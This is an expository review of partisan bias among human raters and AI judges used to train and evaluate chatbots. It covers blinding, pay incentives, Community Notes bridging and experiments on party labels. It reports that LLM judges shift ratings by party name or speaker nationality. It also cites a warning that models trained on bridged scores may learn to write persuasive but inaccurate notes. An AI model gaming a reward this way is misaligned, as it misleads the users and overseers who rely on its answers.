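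Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether seeing a party's name changes how coders label political statements. They asked ten coders to label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as for immigration, against it, or neutral or unclear. They first removed the original party names, then randomly gave each statement one of four party names or none. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another might read the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

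Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) reran the analysis in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* before repeating the test on language models. They found that the Greens' name made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement pro-immigration, mostly instead of neutral. The far-right Freedom Party's name more than halved the odds of a more favourable code. The original abstract seems to describe this effect the wrong way round, but the regression results are clear. Centre-left and centre-right party names made no detectable difference.

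These coders may have been relying on what they expected of a party rather than defending a side. A vague sentence from the Greens probably does express support for immigration, so a coder has good reason to use the party's name when judging what the party meant, but not when classifying the sentence alone. Hiding the name prevents its influence whether the cause is loyalty or expectation, so a developer can use blinding without first working out which it is.

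Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders relied on party names when a statement was ambiguous. Similarly, bias is most likely to change a rater's choice when two answers are close in quality.

### When the content gives the side away

The sentence about a "modern and objective" policy came from the Greens, but readers who didn't know that could attribute it to almost any party. In another statement Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer used, a party demanded, in translation, the immediate abolition of special rights for Turkish citizens. Most Austrian readers would place that statement on the right even without the party's name, so hiding the name would do little to restrain a coder who wanted to mark down the right.

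The rifle-ban example has the same problem. The developer could hide the user, the model and any politician quoted, but a supporter of the ban who reads in answer A that the study found no measurable drop in shootings still knows who would like to hear that. Masking the topic would work better. The developer could replace "rifle ban" with "policy X" and "shootings" with "outcome Y" in the answers and the relevant page of the study. The rater could then check whether each answer matches the study's numbers without knowing whom the result helps. This works only for narrow checks, because a rater who has to decide whether an answer left out an important study needs to know the topic.

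Hiding names can't be expected to remove most of the bias on openly political items, because a conclusion alone can divide readers. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, people who believed that violent video games have harmful effects gave an average quality rating of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that found none. Sceptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15. Some of the difference may come from honest prior beliefs, but Gawronski and colleagues also found strong partisan bias in judgments of claims with no named source.

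### Should a judge know which AI is speaking?

Chatbots are acquiring political reputations. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on the social network X tend to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company, over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks. A rater who knows which company's model wrote an answer could show the same preference when rating it.

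In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much such a reputation matters. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

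Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician they probably disliked. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million donation to President Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. All the information DiGiuseppe and Robison gave participants was true.

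Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer warning reduced the effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the longer warning. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued back more, which looks more like motivated reasoning than a loss of interest.

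This is a good reason to hide the model's name from someone who is comparing two answers. It is less clear what a judge should know in a longer conversation. In the experiment, ChatGPT argued for the expert view, so people who resisted it stayed further from that view. If it had argued for a falsehood, the same resistance would have protected them. The experiment shows that the warning made people less willing to believe what the chatbot told them, but not whether it changed how well they could tell true claims from false ones.

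Judges may sometimes need protection from a slanted system. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, people who talked with a deliberately liberal or conservative chatbot were more likely to adopt opinions that matched its slant. A developer could hide the system's name but tell the judge how often it has been right on similar questions. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results give some hope for this approach, because a general notice that AI systems can be biased, which named no party, barely affected how far people changed their minds.

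### Two experiments on pay

Blinding can't help when raters recognise the side from the content, but money might give them a reason to resist favouring their own. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023). Participants judged the accuracy of 16 news headlines, half of them true. Half appealed more to Democrats and half to Republicans. One of the false ones said that the White House chef had quit because Trump had eaten only fast food for six months. Some participants could earn a bonus of 50 cents for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15.

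In the first experiment, with 462 people, a bonus for accuracy raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Unpaid participants accepted headlines that suited their own side 24 percentage points more often than headlines that suited the other side, and the bonus reduced this gap to 16 points. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other side. Unpaid participants judged these accurate 38% of the time, and paid participants did so 52% of the time. Across the four experiments, pay raised belief in true headlines that suited the other side by 0.47 standard deviations but did not make people clearly better at rejecting false ones. This improvement is still useful, because rejecting unwelcome truths may be the most common partisan mistake.

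Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that pay would reduce partisan bias less for claims people had never seen before. They chose 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, summarised each in about the length of a tweet, and reversed half of them to make them false. In three studies, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged the messages. In the first, paid participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The second study raised both amounts to $1.50.

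The table shows how many percentage points more often people accepted congenial claims than uncongenial ones, averaged over true and false claims:

| Experiment | Largest possible bonus | Gap without bonus | Gap with bonus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 1 | $1 | 24 | 16 | 31% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 1 | $2 | 27 | 18 | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 2 | $30 | 31 | 24 | 22% |

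The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Rathje and colleagues emphasise the third of the bias that disappeared, while Stein and colleagues emphasise the two thirds or more that remained. More surprisingly, a bonus 15 times larger reduced the bias no more than the smaller one did, although this comparison is rough because the two studies by Stein and colleagues used different recruitment websites. In the second study, participants' remaining bias cost them about $7 each.

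All these gaps are much wider than the 10 points that seem typical of factual questions. Rathje and colleagues chose headlines because Democrats and Republicans had disagreed on them in an earlier test. Stein and colleagues' participants had little to rely on except their own beliefs, unlike people reading one of Stagnaro and colleagues' tables.

### Why pay removes only part of the bias

The likely explanation is that pay removes insincere answers but not sincere mistakes. Suppose 100 partisans call an unwelcome true claim false, and 25 of them privately think it is probably true. The bonus gives those 25 a reason to admit it. The other 75 believe the claim is false, so they expect to lose the bonus if they change their answer. Raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1.50 doesn't change what they believe. The same applies to people who reasoned their way to the conclusion they wanted, because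 on Kunda's account they don't notice doing so.

Stein and colleagues' third study tested whether people were merely guessing along party lines when unsure. Its 592 participants could call any message false without gaining or losing anything. In one condition, calling a true message true earned only 50 cents, while calling a false message true cost $1.50, so anyone who was unsure should have chosen "false". Even with these payments, more than half of the partisan gap remained, which suggests that many people were confident in their mistakes.

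Pay probably does more than reduce insincere answers, because the participants Rathje and colleagues paid for accuracy also spent slightly longer on each headline. Some of them may have corrected careless errors. Others may have reported what they thought fact-checkers would say without believing it, which would be a problem for a psychologist measuring belief but not for a developer who needs correct labels.

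Extra effort helps only if the rater has evidence to use. In one experiment, Rathje and colleagues removed the news sources from some of the headlines, and pay seemed to have a smaller effect on those headlines, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, blinding and pay can work against each other, because a rater who wants to be right may use a reliable source's name as evidence. Giving paid raters access to the studies cited in the material they rate would probably reduce bias more than raising the bonus.

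Reminders about accuracy cost less than bonuses but have a weaker effect. In their fourth experiment, Rathje and colleagues told some participants that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods hurts a person's reputation. They also promised these participants feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of true headlines that went against their politics, compared with 35% for people who got neither the message nor a bonus and 49% for people who got the bonus. The message did not clearly reduce the overall partisan gap.

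### Paying raters when there is no answer key

A developer can pay for accuracy only if it knows the right answer, and for much preference data it doesn't. Nobody can look up, for example, which of two summaries of the immigration debate is more balanced. In *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, Axt and To (2024) conclude from earlier research that money can help when the right response is fairly clear and people aren't making an effort, but that it can do nothing or even make judgments worse when the right response is unclear.

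Raters can be paid for accuracy only on questions with known answers, so the usual approach is to mix in some of these as tests. Suppose one item in 20 is a test and a correct answer to it earns $1. A rater who can't tell which items are tests stands to gain an average of 5 cents per item by being right, close to the 6 cents per headline in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. But raters may learn to spot the tests, especially if only the tests have plain factual answers. The correct answers must also favor each party equally often, or raters could earn the bonus by following their party.

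Paying raters for agreeing with one another avoids the need for an answer key but could make partisanship worse. In a pool made up mostly of one party, it would reward raters for predicting that party's opinion. In their second experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some people both for accuracy and for picking out headlines that members of their own party would like. On average, this group accepted 2.42 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 3.01 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.02 for unpaid people. Thinking about what their party would like therefore seems to have removed more than half of the benefit of the accuracy bonus.

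### Deciding on the standard first

Developers can also have raters commit to criteria before judging answers, which gives them less freedom to choose a standard that favours their side. Axt and To describe a hiring experiment in which people who committed to criteria before judging the candidates showed no gender bias. The rater in the rifle-ban example justified choosing answer B by pointing out that A left out the study's small sample. If the rater had agreed beforehand that misreporting a result is worse than omitting the sample size, they could not have justified B that way. The criteria have to be good, since raters can also apply a bad rule consistently.

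A developer could also show raters only a study's methods, record their scores, and then reveal the findings. Celniker and Ditto's results suggest that this should reduce the influence of raters' preferences and prior beliefs. It would suit a dispute about which of two studies deserves more weight. It wouldn't help a rater check whether a chatbot reported a finding correctly, because the rater has to see the finding to do that.

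Raters who already know the result can still ask themselves whether they would accept the same method if the result were reversed. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this approach in *Considering the opposite* (1984), with one experiment on how people judge new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is probably because the question gives a specific comparison to make, even to people who already feel fair and would change nothing if told to be fair.

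The question can also mislead, because an honest reader can have good reason to trust a surprising result less. It is safer to ask about a particular feature of the method, such as whether the sample was large enough. Axt and To also mention that people who consider the opposite may simply settle on a midpoint between two views. That would help a rater who was confidently wrong, but it would make a rater who was right less sure.

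Axt and To call considering the opposite a widely successful strategy, but a more recent test on a business task found modest effects. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the strategy against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Among people who had seen a high number, considering the opposite lowered two of the four reported evaluation scores by about 0.3 standard deviations and made no clear difference to the other two. The task had no political content, so the effect on partisans could be larger or smaller.

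A developer could test for this bias without relying on raters to answer the question honestly. It could write a second version of the rifle-ban item in which the study found a large drop in shootings, answer A correctly reports the drop, and answer B denies it. Half of the raters would judge each version, with the relevant page of the study in front of them. Answer A is accurate in both versions, and raters can check it against the page without having an opinion about the ban. If supporters of the ban choose A much more often when the study found a drop, and opponents do the reverse, the raters are applying different standards, even if they believe they are being fair.

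## Does a politically mixed pool of raters help?

Blinding, pay and debate are meant to make each rater less biased. A developer can also accept that raters are biased and recruit them from both political sides, hoping that the biases cancel out.

### Why more raters are not enough

The hope that individual errors cancel out, which Cameron Martel and colleagues describe in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, applies only to errors that raters don't share. Suppose each rater's score for an answer is the right score plus an error with variance s², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of N raters then has variance

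s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If the raters' errors are independent, ρ is 0, and averaging a hundred raters reduces the variance to 1% of a single rater's. If ρ is 0.3, the fraction left is 0.3 + 0.7/100 = 0.307, or about 31%, so a hundred raters are about as accurate as three independent ones. With the same correlation, ten raters would leave 37% of the variance, and a million would leave 30%.

A mixed pool helps because party loyalty pushes the two sides' errors in opposite directions. Suppose the whole correlation of 0.3 comes from loyalty, which raises half the raters' scores and lowers the other half's by the same amount. These shifts cancel in the average, leaving a variance of 0.7/100, or 0.7% of one rater's. But raters also share errors unrelated to party, such as misreading the same vague instruction. If those account for a third of the correlation, the mixed pool's variance is 0.1 + 0.7/100,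 or about 11% of one rater's.

The two biases cancel less completely when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, as in the half-and-half pool in the rifle-ban example. Full cancellation also requires the biases to be equally strong. Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis found that they are on average, but on any one question one side may be right and the other badly wrong.

### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

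Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested politically mixed crowds on 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article.

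The professionals often disagreed. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. The researchers compared the average score from politically balanced crowds with the fact-checkers' average:

| Crowd | Correlation with the fact-checkers' average |
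|---|---|
| 8 people who saw the publisher's name | 0.58 |
| 12 people who didn't see it | 0.57 |
| 22 people who saw it | 0.66 |

Eight people therefore seem to match a professional fact-checker, and 22 seem to do better. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers' scores contains less random error than one fact-checker's scores. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as much as they agreed with one another would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The crowd of 22 came close to that, even though its members did no research.

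The crowds agreed with the fact-checkers as closely on political articles as on others. However, the experiment gives little direct evidence that mixing the parties helped. A crowd of 26 Democrats did about as well as a balanced crowd of the same size (P = 0.35) and clearly better than a crowd of Republicans. The Democrats may have been more accurate, or the fact-checkers may have shared some of the Democrats' assumptions. Allen and colleagues do cite earlier experiments in which balanced groups made better judgments than one-party groups.

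The balanced crowd was nearly as accurate as the better one-party crowd. This is useful to developers, who can mix the parties without having to know in advance which one will be more accurate.

### Volunteers who choose what to judge

Partisanship was much stronger when people chose their own material. Allen, Martel and Rand studied Birdwatch, a Twitter pilot in which volunteers wrote notes on misleading tweets and rated one another's notes. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's. Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. The volunteers' ratings of notes were also sharply divided:

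| Raters | Own party's notes rated helpful | Other party's notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 87.1% | 25.9% |

These gaps of 40 and 61 points are far larger than the roughly 10 points that seem typical of factual questions. The quality of the notes may explain some of the difference, and volunteers may have rated mostly the notes that annoyed or delighted them.

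Someone who looks for mistakes only in the other party's tweets can still find real ones. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged. For 86% of these, at least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading. Getting one fact-checker to agree is an easy standard to meet, since fact-checkers often disagree, but the result suggests that most of the accusations had some basis.

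AI developers can avoid much of this problem by assigning answers to raters at random. They should probably also keep raters from advertising their politics to one another. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) concluded that overt political signalling limits the benefit of collective work on notes.

### How bridging aggregation works

Twitter couldn't assign its volunteers, so it changed how it combined their ratings. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. X, formerly Twitter, still uses a more elaborate form of it for Community Notes, which succeeded the Birdwatch program. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

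A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The system predicts each one as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The rater factor places the rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor measures which end of that scale the note appeals to. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept measures the note's appeal beyond what the raters' generosity and viewpoints explain.

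The system has no information about which raters are Democrats. It adjusts all these numbers to make its predictions fit the recorded ratings as closely as possible, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar factors. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear in public.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.30, all raters are equally generous, and raters have a factor of −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Eighty people on the left and twenty on the right rate two notes:

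| | Left's average | Right's average | Plain average | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 for raters on the left and 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for raters on the right. Note A has the higher plain average because most of the raters are on the left, but only note B has a high enough intercept to appear.

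If only people on the left had rated note A, their high ratings could reflect either its quality or its politics. The system chooses between these explanations by penalising large intercepts and factors, with a penalty five times as heavy for intercepts. The left's ratings are 0.65 above the overall mean. With the raters' factors held at −1, the fit with the smallest penalty attributes about 0.11 of this to the note's intercept and 0.54 to its factor, so note A stays hidden until people on the right like it too.

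Bridging is most useful when the mix of raters varies from note to note. If equal numbers from each side rated every note, the intercepts in this example would rank the notes in the same order as their plain averages. A developer who can assign a balanced group of raters to every answer therefore gets much of the benefit by simply averaging their ratings.

After a first round of scoring, the 2022 system also dropped raters who had agreed with fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts. This rule and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed about half of the raters. The filter measured agreement with the bridged verdict, whereas the agreement filters that AI developers use measure agreement with the majority. But a rater who correctly defended notes that one side disliked could still look unreliable.

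### How well it works on X

Twitter's earlier rule published notes that at least 84% of raters called helpful. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared this rule with bridging in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while notes chosen by the earlier rule reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans rated the bridged notes as helpful about 10 percentage points more often than notes chosen by the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points more often.

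In a later survey with new notes, bridging reduced agreement by 26%. The researchers had used the first survey to choose the best algorithm, so luck may have inflated its 41% figure. Both surveys measured whether notes persuaded people and seemed helpful, so a persuasive note with a mistake could score well on both.

Most notes never appear. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 2.33 million notes that had at least five ratings and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The share depended heavily on the topic:

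| Topic | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed up to July 2024 later disappeared when their status changed. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024.

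Some unpublished notes are bad, so a low publication rate is not in itself a failure. But bridging produces positive verdicts least often on the divisive topics where a developer most needs help with partisan bias.

### Using bridged ratings to train AI

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models on this kind of score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a draft note. The developer would calculate the note intercept from those simulated ratings and reward the language model for writing notes with high intercepts. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

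AI systems already write notes that people rate under X's bridging system. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer that searched the web and posted 1,614 notes over three months. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. X labels AI-written notes, so some of this difference could reflect opinions about AI.

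X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 versus 0.18.

In February 2026, X began testing Community Notes that an AI drafts and people help revise. Keith Coleman of X described this as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback" (quoted in Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). De, Slaughter and colleagues (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026) studied 19,146 of these notes and 211,850 pieces of human feedback, and used the note intercept to measure how helpful each version was.

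None of these projects tests whether training on bridged ratings makes a chatbot's factual answers less partisan. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on plain average ratings and another on bridged ratings, then comparing their errors on questions whose correct answers favor one side or the other.

### When the middle is wrong

The most serious objection to mixed pools is that equal numbers of raters from each party can still produce a score that doesn't match the evidence. Suppose an accurate answer about a study deserves a score of 0.9. One side gives it 0.9, and the other gives it 0.5 because they dislike the result. A balanced pool averages 0.7, while a pool from the first side alone would have given the correct score. A vague answer saying that "studies disagree" would then outscore the accurate one if everyone gave it 0.75.

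This matters more for a chatbot than for Community Notes. X can leave a post without a note when the two sides don't agree, but a chatbot usually has to answer, so training will favour whichever answer divides people least. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the bridged score would settle on an "optimally inoffensive" style, or learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. They suggest also rewarding models for trying new approaches, which might make the notes less bland but wouldn't make them more accurate.

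One reply is that developers often don't know which side is right. If each party is wrong on some questions, a mixed pool avoids the worst mistakes of both. It will also rarely rank the wrong answer first if bias on factual questions is as modest as it usually seems.

A better approach is to stop asking the pool to settle facts that somebody can check. The developer could have raters or experts compare each answer with the cited study, reject any that misreport it, and use a mixed pool to judge only the tone and fairness of the rest. This would rule out the vague answer before anyone asked whether both sides liked it. It doesn't help when the facts are in dispute and there is no established answer to check against.

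### Which sides, and who records them?

A pool balanced by party can still be unbalanced in other ways. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second scale of viewpoints, largely independent of left and right, improved a model's predictions of ratings it wasn't trained on. They interpret this scale as trust in institutions, partly because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

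Adding the second scale to the formula would not by itself lead to more of these notes being published, because their intercepts were low with or without it. The developer would still have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or to accept agreement across either one, which is more lenient.

The relevant political sides also differ by country. A rater pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans makes little sense for judging answers about German pensions or Indian elections. Bridging has an advantage here because it learns the divisions from the ratings, but it needs enough people to rate each item. Among languages with more than 1,000 notes, *Community Notes* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful ranged from 5.83% in Polish to 24.26% in Serbian.

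Too few ratings can explain some of these differences. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. After the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings, that share rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate.

To balance a pool by party, a developer has to ask raters about their politics. European data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data that organisations may process only under specific conditions, such as explicit consent. Choosing workers by party could also count as discrimination in places where the law protects political affiliation.

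Bridging doesn't require asking raters about their politics, but it still leaves some privacy risk. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads uses only contributors' rating history. Yet a rating history can reveal a person's politics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the viewpoints of more than a million raters from data that X publishes. An AI developer could reduce the risk by asking for consent, storing political information apart from names, and releasing only group results.

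### Averages, votes and separate models

The way a developer combines ratings can matter as much as whom it recruits. Suppose eight supporters of the rifle ban and two opponents score the two answers from the earlier example. Supporters give the accurate answer 0.4 and the inaccurate one 0.6, while opponents give them 0.9 and 0.1. These invented raters are much more biased than most real ones, which makes the differences easy to see:

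| Method | Accurate answer | Inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 8 votes |
| Average with each side counting for half | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Separate model for supporters | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Separate model for opponents | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Majority voting does worst because the larger side wins. The plain average produces a tie. Giving each side equal weight picks the accurate answer, but the two opponents then determine half of the result, so one careless person among them could change it. Recruiting more opponents would be safer than giving two people so much weight.

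A developer can keep the full spread by storing all ten scores instead of a single verdict. Ali and colleagues found that this reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. If the developer also records or infers each rater's side, it can see that the disagreement is political and try different ways of combining the scores. Li and colleagues propose a reward model that would keep this information by predicting different people's ratings separately. But if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the developer still needs a rule for choosing it.

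Separate models avoid that choice by giving each group the answers it prefers. This can be reasonable for questions of value, such as how much weight to give liberty or safety in a discussion of gun laws. But if the question is what the study found, supporters of the ban would get the wrong answer because it is the one they prefer.

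## Do AI judges avoid the problem?

A developer can also replace the rater with a language model that scores answers against written instructions. The model can't disappoint friends or lose its place in a party, so Kahan's explanation of identity-protective reasoning doesn't apply to it. It can still make one-sided errors, because people wrote its instructions and much of the text it learned from.

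### Feedback from written principles

In AI feedback, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a set of principles, and training then proceeds much as in RLHF. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of principles a developer might write. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its Claude models for answers that better match a list of traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the speaker as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree".

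Somebody still has to decide which issues those are. Whether a rifle ban is wise is clearly one of them, and what a particular study found is not. But whether such bans reduce shootings in general could be classified either way, and the writer's politics may influence the choice. Anthropic also lists gun control among the subjects on which Claude should offer information or perspectives without taking sides. A judge that applied this rule too broadly could mark down a plain report of the study's result.

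People also remain part of the process. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company trains the model toward the values in a published "constitution" and still has workers select preferred answers.

Moving the decision into a document lets critics read it and object to it, which they can't do with the private reasons of a thousand raters. But a single mistake then affects every rating. Copies of one judge model also mostly make the same errors, so those errors don't cancel out as they can in a mixed pool.

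### Party names and nationalities

Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the Austrian party-label experiment on four older language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each model labelled all 200 immigration statements five times, once without a party name and once under each of four party names. Naming the Greens made a pro-immigration label 13.9 percentage points more likely, naming the Social Democrats made it 6.7 points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made it 15.9 points less likely. The human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

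These figures are averages over all the statements, many of which were probably too clear for a party name to matter. For a statement of average content, the published coefficients imply that the Greens' name raised the chance of a pro-immigration label from about 14% to 60%. Vallejo Vera and Driggers compare this 46-point rise with a 22-point rise for people and conclude that party names influence models more. They attribute the effect to training text, in which certain parties often appear alongside certain positions. If they are right, the effect reflects an expectation about parties, much like the one that probably influenced the human coders.

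A speaker's stated nationality can also affect an AI judge's ratings. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on political and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including with no source, attributed to a named AI model, and attributed to "a person from China". Without a source, the models' average agreement was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written the statement.

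When the same statements were attributed to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was largest for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. A pro-China bias would have produced the opposite result. The DeepSeek model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position. In this example, the model apparently judged how well the statement fit the speaker rather than whether it was sound.

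A developer can prevent much of this by deleting the source before the judge sees the text. But judges that agree closely when no source is shown could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

### Judges with an assigned politics

Models can imitate partisan judgment when a prompt gives them a political character. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six models answer a political questionnaire while playing characters from a set of 200,000 written descriptions. They then selected the characters with the most extreme answers and had the models play them while classifying harmful content.

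The characters barely changed overall accuracy, but they changed which content the models called harmful. Characters with similar politics agreed with one another more than with their opponents, particularly in larger models. On a task about political targets, they tended to defend their own side. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this bias, just as an overall test score can hide a human rater's partisanship.

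Judge models aren't usually told to play a partisan, so their behavior without such instructions is more relevant. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four earlier experiments on political motivated reasoning, including the one on the American energy law. The models received the same information and instructions as the original participants, but no political character. Their responses did not follow the human pattern. Across the conditions of each experiment, the highest correlation between a model's average answers and people's was 0.53, and most were far lower.

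This is some evidence that ordinary judge models don't reason like partisans, but it doesn't show that they are impartial. A model could fail to match people because it has a different bias or answers erratically. Several models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to exclude them from some comparisons. Telling participants they will have to justify their party affiliation also can't have the same effect on a model, which has no party.

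A model without an assigned character can still have political leanings. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. Developers should therefore test an AI judge on each topic separately, since one with no lean on average could still favour one side on guns and the other on taxes.

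### A test that hides the countries

The best recent evidence in favour of AI judges comes from *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which asked seven open-weight models to analyse invented violations of international law, then swapped the countries. For example, Iran attacks Israel in one version and Israel attacks Iran in the other, with every other detail unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 read both analyses and scored the inconsistency between them from 0 to 15, looking for differences such as loaded wording or selective use of legal standards. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones.

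The judge itself could have been biased about the countries. To check, Abboud and colleagues replaced the countries' names, capitals and leaders with labels such as "Country X" in 1,050 pairs of analyses and had the judge score them again. Scores for countries in conflict or tension fell by 0.25 points out of 15, compared with 0.05 for fictional countries, so the identifying details had raised the real countries' scores by only about 0.2 points.

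Hiding the names had a larger effect on the judge's decisions about which country an analysis favoured. The judge labelled 78% of the one-sided pairs involving Israel as favouring Israel when the names were visible, and 50% when they were hidden. For the United States, the share fell from 79% to 54%, and 11 of the 24 countries moved closer to an even split. Abboud and colleagues couldn't tell whether the visible names biased the judge or helped it identify what the analyses implied. Their judge therefore seems fairly reliable about how unevenly a model treats two countries, but less reliable about which country benefits.

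A second judge, GLM-4.7, also scored every pair. It scored the seven models 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on bias than Claude did, but ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). A developer could use either judge to choose the more even-handed of two models. But the result of a rule such as "release the model if it scores below 4" would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

These results look much better than those of Germani and Spitale, partly because the tasks differ. A judge can compare wording directly when it is given both versions of an analysis, but it has more reason to rely on information about the speaker when it rates a single statement. Claude Opus 4.5 is also newer than the four models Germani and Spitale tested.

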